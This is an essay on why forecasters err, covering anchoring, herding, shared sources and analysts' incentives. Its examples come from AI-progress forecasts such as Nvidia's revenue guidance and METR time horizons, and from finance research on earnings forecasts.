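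AI has also had a long run of good news, so the model would predict that forecasters now expect too much of it. But in the following cases, the forecasts were mostly too low.

### Nvidia and its analysts

On 26 August 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told investors that it expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar year 2027). Analysts' consensus had been 44% (Kyal 2026, *Nvidia postQ*). The guidance implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion (calculated in Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*), compared with the roughly $570 billion analysts had expected. About $100 billion of the gap came from the higher growth rate, and the rest from a higher estimate for the current year.

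A year earlier, analysts' consensus revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 had been about $310 billion, according to the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives' *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries* (2026). They had since raised it by about $264 billion, but the guidance was still some $125 billion higher. If revenue matches the guidance, the remaining error will be nearly half the size of the revision, much as in the four-company example. One company is not enough to estimate a slope, though, and Nvidia attracts attention because its growth has been exceptional.

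The 44% forecast was not unreasonable when analysts made it. Nvidia's revenue had been roughly doubling every year. If an ordinary company grows 10% a year, a forecast of 44% implies that a share of about 0.4 of Nvidia's growth above that rate would persist, and a forecast of 70% implies about 0.7. Chan and colleagues found that sales growth persists more than earnings growth, but few companies sustain anything close to Nvidia's pace.

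Nvidia's guidance could still prove too low or too high, since fiscal 2028 does not end until January 2028. Nvidia has reason to be cautious, because a company that promises less is more likely to beat expectations, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that demand was growing much faster than 70% and that supply was the limit. But some of the demand depends on Nvidia's own money. It had guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of obligations, mostly for a data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI, and it expected AI labs to provide about a quarter of its business in the coming year. If the labs cannot pay for the chips they plan to buy, the old consensus may turn out to be closer than the guidance.

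Results since then have supported the guidance. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 103% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected $109 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). The company also raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 to about 75% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*).

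Analysts' revenue forecast for the October quarter was within 1% of Nvidia's guidance of $108 billion, even though revenue had beaten the consensus by about 4% the quarter before. Analysts seem to have anchored strongly on that guidance, though they may also have been content to publish a number Nvidia could beat.

Investors may have been less attached to the old figures. Nvidia's shares rose only about 4% in after-hours trading on the August guidance, and MBI Deep Dives infers that investors' private estimates differ from the published consensus. Investors might also have believed the revenue figure but doubted that such high profit margins would last. Later share prices don't help distinguish these explanations, because the shares fell more than 36% in the month before the November results, a period that included Huang's resignation.

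### A starting figure four months out of date

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest invited people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. One was the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their current rate of sales expressed as a yearly total. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as high.

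The survey told forecasters that the current figure was $4.7 billion, but this relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters took $4.7 billion as the value at the end of 2024, the error splits neatly in two:

$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \frac{6.4}{4.7} \times \frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7} \approx 1.36 \times 1.40$$

The forecast was too low because it started from a stale figure and underestimated growth. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold in a year, and it grew about 4.75-fold. The stale starting figure accounts for 0.44 of the total error of 0.93 doublings, slightly less than half.

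This is probably the most that the stale figure can explain. A forecaster who realized that it dated from August would have had sixteen months of growth to predict. Growing from $4.7 billion to $16 billion in that time takes a factor of 2.5 a year, which would have put revenue at $6.4 billion in December 2024, the correct figure. On this reading, the forecasters started from the right figure, and their whole error was to expect revenue to grow 2.5-fold over the following year when it grew 4.75-fold.

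The forecasters' own explanations are inconclusive. Many of those who gave one extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Starting from $4.7 billion, that gives $9 billion to $14 billion, which is below the median forecast. Starting from $6.4 billion, it gives $13 billion to $19 billion. But only 33 of the more than 300 people who answered the question explained their forecasts, and they may not have been typical.

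Some forecasters may have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which would have lowered their forecasts. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, since nine of the 33 explanations referred to annualized revenue and only two clearly referred to the full year. Forecasters were also too confident. Only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the answer.

The same survey has an example of the opposite error. After OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark went from too low to slightly too high.

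### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon shows how an expert can anchor on a trend. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. At the long-run growth rate of about 3.6 times a year, this would reach 18 hours a year later. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Planned Obsolescence blog, 2026).

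METR's estimates of the faster trend would have given much higher figures. At 6.9 times a year, its estimate for models released since 2023, five hours would grow to about 34 in a year. At 17 times a year, its estimate for models released since 2024, five hours would grow to 85. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's 24 hours is somewhat less than halfway from the long-run forecast to the 34-hour one.

Whether that was an error depends on how much weight the short recent record deserved. Cotra changed her mind because of METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the model with the five-hour horizon. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour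 tasks after ten more months of progress.

If the models that METR tested in November have a horizon of about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's original range, the January forecast was too low by roughly 0.7 doublings and the March guess of more than 100 hours was too high by at least 1.3. Such overshooting produces a negative slope in the revision test.

Cotra had made ten other forecasts on the same day in January, and scored them in August with help from two AI models, again on Planned Obsolescence. Each of five areas had an easier task, given an 80% chance of success by the end of the year, and a harder one, given a 20% chance. AI had already completed two of the easier tasks, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and finishing a Pokémon game. It had also proved enough new theorems that Cotra considered the harder mathematics forecast, a paper fit for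 a top journal, "beaten in spirit". AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

These errors are in the same direction as the 24-hour forecast's, but they are not independent of it. All the forecasts came from one person's view of AI progress on one day, and a single burst of progress could make many of them too low at once. Cotra also picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

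### Timelines that move both ways

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, is harder to judge. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. According to Epoch AI, co-author Eli Lifland at one point had a median forecast of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence, later than the title suggests. The group has moved its published timelines both later and earlier, and people can interpret the same revisions as openness to evidence or as overreaction to the latest news.

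The revision test cannot settle this yet because it requires outcomes, and the milestones have not arrived. An older test uses only the revisions. Forecasters who adjust too slowly tend to revise repeatedly in the same direction, because each revision makes only part of the needed change, whereas those who overreact tend to reverse themselves. In 1987, William Nordhaus found the first pattern in forecasts of economic growth and concluded that forecasters "hold on to their prior view too long", as Campbell and Sharpe recount.

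Timelines that move in both directions do not show the slow, one-way pattern. But a forecaster who handles news perfectly will also change direction often, because good and bad surprises are equally hard to foresee. If each revision is as likely to move the date later as earlier, four in a row will point the same way only one time in eight. Telling a perfect forecaster from one who overreacts would take a long series of revisions.

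Forecast dates, unlike growth rates, can move back just because time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 15% chance of arriving in any given year, which puts the median date a little over four years away. If a year passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median is still a little over four years away, so the published date moves back by a year. A run of such delays looks like repeated over-optimism, but the odds may have been right all along. To show an error in the group's timelines, critics need to find revisions larger than the passage of time explains, or check its predictions of quantities that can be measured sooner, such as time horizons and AI companies' revenue.

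## Herding and shared error

Forecasters can anchor on past figures, such as last year's earnings, but they also read one another's work and often anchor on somebody else's forecast. Herding means moving a forecast towards other people's and giving too little weight to one's own information. Anti-herding means exaggerating one's differences from the consensus.

Agreement alone doesn't show herding. Suppose ten analysts all expect a retailer to earn $2 a share. Nine of them may have copied the first, or all ten may have relied on the same sales figures. If the retailer earns $1.50, all ten are wrong either way, but the cause affects the remedy. Hiding the analysts' forecasts from one another would prevent copying, but it wouldn't correct misleading sales figures.

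### Why forecasters follow one another

Some forecasters follow others because they learn from them. An analyst who privately estimates $2.20, and then sees that twenty competent colleagues average $2.00, has a good reason to lower the estimate. Following becomes a problem in an "information cascade", where so many people have already given the same answer that the next person ignores their own evidence and repeats it. Later observers see one more person giving that answer, though the repetition adds no new information.

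Concern for reputation is the other main cause of herding. In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who care what employers think of their ability. In their model, able managers tend to reach similar conclusions because they all see part of the truth, while less able ones see only noise. A manager who agrees with the others therefore looks able, and one who is wrong along with everyone else can blame bad luck. Brett Trueman applied similar reasoning to analysts in 1994. Investors judge an analyst's ability partly from the forecasts, so an analyst may publish a figure close to earlier ones even when private information doesn't justify it.

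### Evidence that analysts herd

*Herding among security analysts* (Welch, 2000) found that each new recommendation to buy or sell a share influenced the next two analysts. Welch traced this to short-lived information in the latest revisions, so analysts seem to have been learning from one another. The consensus also attracted analysts, but no more strongly when it was right about later share prices than when it was wrong. If analysts had joined the consensus because their own research supported it, its pull should have been stronger when it was right. Investors seem to know that analysts herd. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) found that share prices reacted more to a revised recommendation when it moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer.

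*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) reports that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early and revised more often.

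The job losses are good evidence that young analysts have a reason to herd, but the closeness of their forecasts to the consensus is weaker evidence that they do. An honest forecaster who knows less about a company should rely more on what others think. The same doubt applies to *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026), which reports strong herding among analysts who have just changed employers but no significant overall effect on their accuracy.

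Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, compared the accuracy of bold and herding forecasts. They called a revised forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and herding otherwise. Bold forecasts were more accurate, but analysts with more experience and better records were more likely to make them, so the comparison doesn't show that a hesitant analyst would improve by being bolder. Herding revisions were also more closely related to the remaining forecast error than bold revisions were. As in the revision test, a predictable remaining error suggests that the analysts had not used everything they knew.

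### Testing for exaggeration

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tests for herding indirectly, because a direct test would compare each published forecast with what the analyst privately believed, which nobody can observe.

Suppose the consensus is $2.00 a share and an analyst's honest estimate, after considering everything including the consensus, is $2.20. If outcomes are normally distributed around that estimate with a standard deviation of 20 cents, half of them will be below $2.20. An analyst who herds might publish $2.10 instead, and only 31% of outcomes will be below that. If the analyst exaggerates and publishes $2.30, 69% will be below it.

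The test statistic averages this probability with its mirror image for forecasts below the consensus. With $F$ for the forecast and $C$ for the consensus at the time:

$$S = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{outcome} < F \mid F > C) + P(\text{outcome} > F \mid F < C)\big]$$

Honest forecasts give an $S$ of 0.5, while herding gives a lower value and anti-herding a higher one. Shared evidence doesn't distort the result, because analysts who read the same report and honestly publish nearly identical forecasts will still be too high about as often as too low over many companies.

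Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012) explain in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States* that averaging the two probabilities also keeps general optimism from biasing the test. Suppose exaggeration alone would make both probabilities 0.6. If analysts are also too optimistic, forecasts above the consensus might be too high 70% of the time and forecasts below it too low only 50% of the time, but the average is still 0.6.

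Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their earnings forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (2009) reports the same for Germany. Pierdzioch and colleagues applied the same test to more than 20,000 forecasts of new housing construction and also found anti-herding, which was associated with lower accuracy in Canada and the United States.

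The evidence from currency forecasts is more mixed. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt ran a version of the test separately for each forecaster, using data for nine currencies up to 2024. They found no significant bias in 51% of cases, anti-herding in 31% and herding in 18%. Another test, of whether forecasters later revise towards the consensus, pointed to herding in 86% of cases, but only 44% when they used an older consensus that forecasters were sure to have seen. They treat this evidence with caution, because a forecaster whose first estimate was too high by chance will tend to lower it later even without looking at anyone else's.

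Analysts may deliberately exaggerate how much they differ from the consensus, because the public remembers the one forecaster who got an unusual result right. They may also trust their own information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie's *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* attributes errors in forecasts of the US economy to this overconfidence. Bernhardt's test can't separate the two explanations, since the published forecast is too far from the consensus in both cases.

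Other researchers still find herding. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* found evidence of it by studying mergers between brokers, which leave fewer analysts covering a company. In the study's theory, when the number of forecasters falls, their forecasts spread out if each one wants to match the others and draw closer together if each wants to be different.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Inexperienced analysts could exaggerate less than experienced ones even if both groups exaggerate. Welch's study and Jegadeesh and Kim's both cover recommendations, which have only a few grades and can't be checked against a reported figure. For earnings forecasts, Bernhardt's test makes it hard to argue that the typical analyst herds, though some may.

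### What averaging leaves behind

Forecasters can share an error whether or not they imitate one another. Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares, with variance $v_{\text{shared}}$, and a part of their own, with variance $v_{\text{own}}$. If the individual parts are independent, the mean squared error of the average of $N$ forecasts is

$$v_{\text{shared}} + \frac{v_{\text{own}}}{N}$$

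Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term, individual error. If shared error is typically 10 points and individual error is typically 20, one person's total error is typically 22.4 points. The table compares a group of such forecasters with one whose members are just as inaccurate individually but share no error.

| Forecasters | Typical error of the average, nothing shared | Typical error of the average, some shared |
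|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 10.2 |

Only a fifth of each person's squared error is shared, yet a hundred such forecasters do about as well as five independent ones.

The spread of the forecasts doesn't reveal the shared error, because it depends only on the individual errors. In this example, the hundred forecasts scatter around their average by about 20 points. If every forecaster then moved halfway towards the average, the scatter would fall to 10 points, but the average would stay the same and would still typically be wrong by 10.2 points. Someone who saw the revised forecasts and assumed they were independent would expect the average to be wrong by only about 1 point.

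Forecasters in the Blue Chip survey, a long-running panel on the US economy, may have come to share errors. Ferderer and Freedman (2017) found that their disagreement about future economic growth fell sharply over two decades while the consensus became less accurate. They attribute this to herding, but they also use that term for forecasters adopting similar models, which can lead them to share an error without looking at one another's forecasts.

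### Forecasting in turn

When people forecast one after another, imitation can make their average less accurate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and five people privately estimate 120, 95, 90, 105 and 90. The first publishes 120, and each later person publishes a figure halfway between their own estimate and the average of the forecasts already published. The private estimates average 100, but the published forecasts average about 107 because the first one pulls the later ones up.

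| Forecaster | Private estimate | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 95 | 107.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 101.9 |
| 4 | 105 | 107.4 |
| 5 | 90 | 99.6 |
| Average | 100 | 107.3 |
| Average distance from 100 | 10 | 7.4 |

Seeing earlier forecasts made the five forecasters individually more accurate but their average less accurate. The first estimate affects every later forecast, so it gets 49% of the weight in the published average instead of an equal 20%. Copying would have helped if the first estimate had been right. But if all five forecasters are equally good and their errors are independent, the published average will typically be about 24% further from the true value than the average of their private estimates.

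Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, use an identity that shows where the accuracy goes:

$$(\text{error of the average})^2 = \text{average squared error} - \text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Subtracting it from the average squared error of the forecasts gives the squared error of their average. For the private estimates, both figures are 130, so they cancel. The published forecasts have a smaller average squared error, 103, but their diversity is only 50. That leaves a squared error of 53, so their average is off by 7.3.

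### The Estimize experiment

Da and Huang found the same trade-off in real forecasts on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings. About a third of the users they studied were financial professionals, and the rest included students and people working in technology. Before forecasting, users could look at a page showing the company's past earnings, the current Estimize average and every individual forecast. The site logged who had looked.

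Da and Huang studied 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015. Users who had viewed the page for more than five seconds came about 0.7 cents a share closer to the result than users who forecast the same earnings without looking. When Da and Huang compared each user only with themselves, the gain fell to about 0.3 cents. But an average made up entirely of users who had looked was an estimated 3.8 cents further from the result than an average of users who had not, a large gap given the median error of 3 cents. When Da and Huang averaged the two groups separately for each announcement, the average of those who had not looked was closer 59% of the time.

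Users chose whether to look, however, and those with little to contribute may have looked more often. So in 2015 Da and Huang persuaded Estimize to run an experiment. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the Estimize average and the individual forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had made their own forecast. These "blind" users could still see the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time by a user who could see everything, and kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs.

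Individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about 0.2 cents, but their average was closer to the result for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, which looks too small. If the two averages were equally good, the blind average would be closer for at least 62 of the 103 announcements with a probability of about 1 in 40. That is still reasonable evidence, but a small true advantage would not be surprising.

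In a pilot with 13 stocks, users could revise their blind forecasts as soon as the site showed them everyone else's. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the ten differences were tiny. For Apple, the blind average was off by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. For Gilead, revising brought the average 2.9 cents closer. The total errors in cents across all 13 stocks were almost identical, so the pilot does not show that blind averages were more accurate by a useful amount.

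Estimize found the results convincing and made all first forecasts blind from November 2015. For the same companies, its average forecast beat the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the change. The improvement was smaller where more than 30 people had forecast. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so something other than the blind forecasts could have contributed.

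The study also helps reconcile the evidence for herding with the evidence for exaggeration. Da and Huang's estimates imply that users who had not looked at the page gave their own information about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their forecasts most accurate. For users who had looked, the figure was about 1.2. By Bernhardt's standard both groups anti-herded, even though looking at the page moved forecasts towards the crowd's.

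Forecasters who want to be accurate should rely heavily on what others have already published. But if everybody does this, the average counts the same public information many times and dilutes what each person knows privately. Some overconfidence in private information can therefore make the average more accurate, even though it makes individual forecasts less accurate. Da and Huang suggest that such overconfidence may be one reason the Estimize average is more accurate than Wall Street's.

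### Forecasting sites and AI

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus show visitors the community's estimate, although Metaculus hides it for an initial period on many questions. The Estimize results suggest that seeing it makes individual forecasters more accurate and the community's estimate somewhat less so. The loss is probably smaller for AI than for earnings. An Estimize user may work for the company or shop there and know something other users don't. Most people who forecast when AI will reach some milestone rely on public information, so the community's estimate loses less private information when they defer to it.

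Well-known forecasters may have more influence on other people's forecasts. On Estimize, the users whose forecasts were viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but the average forecast tended to move in their direction. A widely read scenario such as *AI 2027* could similarly shift many people's forecasts without making them better.

Bernhardt's test could in principle detect herding on these sites, since they record each forecast and the community's estimate at the time. It would not work on questions where AI progress exceeded almost everyone's expectations. If all the forecasts are too low, the first probability in the formula is 0 and the second is 1, so $S$ is 0.5 whether or not the forecasters herded.

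### Shared sources

People who forecast AI progress also share much of their evidence. Many of them start from METR's time horizons, so an error in METR's measurements would push their forecasts in the same direction even if they never saw each other's forecasts. The revenue question in the AI Digest survey is a small example. If the out-of-date starting figure lowered people's forecasts, adding more forecasters would not have averaged out that error.

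Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy in a 2022 tournament that included questions about AI. But medians, like averages, remove only the errors that differ between forecasters. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records has the same limit if they read the same reports as everyone else.

### Experts guessing what other experts think

AI experts also belong to small, overlapping circles, so one might expect them to know one another's views. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) tested this by surveying 67 people in early 2025. Participants estimated the probability that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of their own expert group.

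| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts (18) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds researchers (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, scientists and other academics (20) | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters (7) | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts greatly overestimated how sceptical their colleagues were, and this was the only statistically significant gap. Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. Participants may have believed that they had special insight or that other people are too conservative. Professional pressure may keep people from saying in public that they expect digital minds soon, making the view seem rarer than it is. That would resemble the position of young analysts, for whom a bold forecast is a risk. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and the participants may not have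 allowed for this. The seven forecasters erred in the other direction, but the group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

Such misjudgments matter because people herd towards the consensus they believe exists. An AI expert who privately thought the probability was 50%, but believed colleagues put it at 32% and moved halfway towards them, would publish 41%. If many experts did the same, their published forecasts would seem to confirm the mistaken belief. The survey doesn't show that anyone did this, and nobody yet knows which probability is closest to the truth.

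Some participants borrowed figures from others. One based the lower end of the forecast on a published estimate of 0.1% for 2030. The philosophers who published that estimate meant it as a conservative minimum and thought the real chance was much higher.

Caviola and Saad also recruited participants partly through professional contacts and research groups that study digital minds, and they warn that the sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible. If so, this raises the group's median, and recruiting another 67 people through the same networks would make the result look more certain but leave it equally skewed.

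## Incentives, selective coverage and optimism

Some forecasters stay close to the consensus to protect their careers, whatever they privately believe. Money and access to information can also move a published forecast away from its author's honest estimate, often in a predictable direction. Pointing out the mistake may help an analyst who honestly overestimates how much of a company's past growth will last, but one who publishes a high figure to bring in business already knows it is too high.

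### How analysts earn their pay

Brokers seldom charge clients directly for research. In *Analysts' Conflict of Interest and Biases in Earnings Forecasts* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok explain that research brings in money in other ways, such as through trading commissions. A buy recommendation may interest any investor, while a sell recommendation mostly interests people who already own the shares.

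The other route is investment banking. A company selling new shares pays a bank, called the underwriter, to organize the sale, and companies like to hire a bank whose analyst speaks well of them. Michaely and Womack report in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that analysts who helped to win such deals in the 1990s could expect bonuses two to four times as large as other analysts'. They quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

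Analysts also have a reputational incentive to be accurate. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asked money managers to rank analysts, partly on their earnings estimates and stock picks, and the top-ranked analysts earned much more. A flattering forecast is therefore riskiest for an analyst when investors can soon check it.

### What underwriters' analysts forecast

If checking restrains bias, underwriters' analysts should be most optimistic about things that are hard to verify. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, tested this on already listed US companies that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. They paired each forecast by an analyst at the lead underwriter with one made for the same company at about the same time by an analyst whose bank had not underwritten its shares.

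| Published before the share sale | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings this year, as a share of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Earnings next year, as a share of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Earnings growth per year over five years | 21.29% | 20.73% |
| "Buy" or "strong buy" | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| "Sell" or "strong sell" | 0.7% | 5.8% |

Underwriters' analysts and unaffiliated analysts made practically identical earnings forecasts. The underwriters' analysts made slightly higher growth forecasts, which take five years to check, and much more optimistic recommendations, which usually come with no date or target return. Investors had partly worked this out. The share price fell further after a "hold" from an underwriter's analyst than after one from an unaffiliated analyst, presumably because investors suspected that the underwriter's analyst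 meant "sell".

The gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts' growth forecasts is only 0.56 points, a small fraction of the errors that Bordalo and colleagues found in such forecasts, so underwriting relationships explain very little of those errors. But the comparison measures only the extra bias at banks that won the underwriting business. Unaffiliated analysts may also have been biased if their banks hoped to win it next time.

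The underwriters' analysts may also have been sincere. A company choosing among several banks will tend to pick one whose analyst already likes it, so that analyst will be unusually positive even without any distortion. Lin and McNichols found that the gap in recommendations existed three years before the share sale, more than doubled around it and then shrank again. They concluded that both explanations fit this pattern.

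### Newly listed companies

Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. US rules barred underwriters' analysts from commenting for the first 25 days after a listing. In the month after that, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more buy recommendations than analysts at other brokers. The shares they recommended had typically been falling, while those that other brokers recommended had been rising, which suggests that some underwriters were trying to support the price.

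Share prices rose 2.7% when an underwriter recommended the shares and 4.4% when another broker did. Investors therefore discounted underwriters' recommendations, but by far too little, because over the two years from the day of listing the shares that underwriters recommended returned over 50 percentage points less than those that other brokers recommended.

Underwriters might have had worse analysts, so Michaely and Womack compared each broker's recommendations of its clients with its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of the 14 brokers, recommended shares did better when the company was not a client. If client status made no difference, 12 or more of the 14 would show this pattern less than 1% of the time. A general lack of skill therefore can't explain the difference, but analysts may have sincerely favored companies they had helped bring to market.

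Lin and McNichols, by contrast, found that investors who followed underwriters' recommendations did no worse than those who followed other analysts. The companies in their study already had a public record, which makes exaggeration easier to spot. Lin and McNichols also counted returns only while a recommendation was in force.

### Promotion for optimists

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, asked whether employers reward optimism. They had no salary data, so they tracked moves between prestigious brokers, such as Goldman Sachs, and less prestigious ones, for about 12,000 analysts at some 600 firms from 1983 to 2000.

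Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. When analysts covered their own bank's underwriting clients, their job security depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the ten years before.

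These results show that optimistic analysts did well, but not that any analyst changed a forecast to get promoted. Naturally optimistic analysts may also be good at selling shares, and brokers may promote them for that. The distinction hardly matters for the average forecast, because the optimists end up at the most influential firms either way.

### Bias as the price of information

Analysts who please a company's managers may learn more from them. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, argued that this can make a biased forecast more accurate than an honest one. A simplified version of the trade-off shows how. Suppose an honest forecast has a mean squared error of $V$, and raising the forecast by $b$ persuades managers to share information that reduces the noise by $kb$. The mean squared error becomes

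$$b^2 + V - kb$$

which is smallest when $b = k/2$. Take an honest forecast that is typically off by 10 cents a share, so that $V$ is 100, and let $k$ be 8. The best choice is to forecast 4 cents too high. The mean squared error falls to 16 + 100 − 32 = 84, so the typical error is 9.2 cents. An investor who knows about the 4 cents can subtract them and cut the typical error to 8.2 cents.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied forecasts made between 1983 and June 2000. They sorted analysts by whether their first and last forecasts of the same earnings were too high or too low. Those who started too high and ended too low were more accurate than other analysts and less likely to lose their jobs. Both advantages were larger when earnings were hard to predict, which is when access to management should be most valuable.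 They also existed at brokers with no investment-banking business, so the desire to win underwriting deals cannot be the whole explanation.

These analysts were also more experienced, worked for larger brokers and were more likely to be stars in the *Institutional Investor* poll. Ke and Yu think managers prefer to cooperate with influential analysts, but such analysts may also forecast better for other reasons.

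### Dropping the companies an analyst dislikes

A consensus can be too high even if every published forecast is honest. Say ten analysts estimate a company's growth at 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 16%, which averages to the true figure of 10%. If the two most pessimistic analysts stop covering the company, the average rises to 11.25%.

*The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) describes a study by Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien of 523 analysts at 129 brokers who covered 3,774 companies. Analysts tended to start covering a company when they had good news about it and to stop when they had bad news, so their last published opinion of a company they dropped rarely reflected what they had learned. Companies that analysts had just added earned a higher return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) than those they already covered, and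 companies they dropped earned a lower one.

Analysts who kept covering a company were slow with bad news too. The median gap was 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades. McNichols suggested several reasons: buy recommendations generate more trading, managers are a source of information and future business, and some analysts wait, hoping the next news will be better.

An analyst's silence can be informative. Van Binsbergen and colleagues cite work by Anna Scherbina showing that companies tend to report disappointing earnings when a larger share of their analysts have stopped revising their forecasts. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) assumes that analysts prefer to spend their limited time on companies they expect to do well, and treats coverage as a sign of those expectations.

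### Forecasts that a company can beat

Just before a company announces its earnings, its managers want a forecast low enough to beat, because the share price falls more when the company misses the consensus than it rises when the company beats it by the same amount.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, traced how analysts' earnings forecasts changed in the year before each earnings announcement, using US data from 1984 to 2001. Forecasts began too high and came down steadily. Until the early 1990s, they ended too high or about right. From 1992, the median forecast fell slightly below actual earnings in the last few months before the announcement.

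*The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, the 2001 working-paper version by Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, gives the size of the forecast errors for a typical $30 share. Twelve months ahead, the median forecast over the whole period was 8.4 cents too high and the mean was 27 cents too high. In the final month, the median forecast was about 0.9 cents too low in 1992–94 and 1.5 cents too low in 1995–98. An error of about a cent can decide whether a company beats the consensus.

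Managers had gained a reason to care about the share price just after an announcement. The average value of chief executives' stock options grew by more than 680% between 1980 and 1994, while their salaries and bonuses grew by 97%. Companies increasingly barred their executives from trading in the weeks before an announcement, which concentrated their sales just after it. In May 1991 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in effect let executives sell shares as soon as they exercised an option, instead of having to wait six months.

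Richardson and colleagues then tested whether forecasts were easiest to beat where managers had the most to gain. For an average company, the chance that the last forecast was too low was 66% if executives were net sellers afterwards and 54% if they were not. Executives might have sold because of good news that surprised everybody, which would produce the same link. But forecasts also switched from too high early in the quarter to too low at the end more often where executives then sold, at 27% against 21%. The evidence does not show what managers told analysts.

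The two errors also explain why researchers disagree about whether analysts are optimistic or pessimistic. Forecasts made a year ahead are optimistic, while final forecasts from the late 1990s are pessimistic, even though the same analysts made both while serving the same managers.

Between the late 1980s and 1999–2000, the share of US companies whose quarterly results matched or beat analysts' final consensus forecast rose from 49% to 76%. Chan and colleagues argued that the timing points to incentives, because habits of thought such as extrapolating too far should not change much in a decade, but the rewards for good news did. The tendency was weaker among analysts at firms with no investment-banking business, and there was no such rise in foreign markets, where competition for banking deals was milder. Managers can also beat a forecast by adjusting their accounts, but analysts who deal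 with them constantly should learn to expect that.

Investment banking is not the only source of bias. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison by Cowen and co-authors for 1998 to 2000, in which analysts at investment banks were less optimistic than those at brokers with no underwriting business. Brokers that depend on trading commissions also have a reason to encourage buying.

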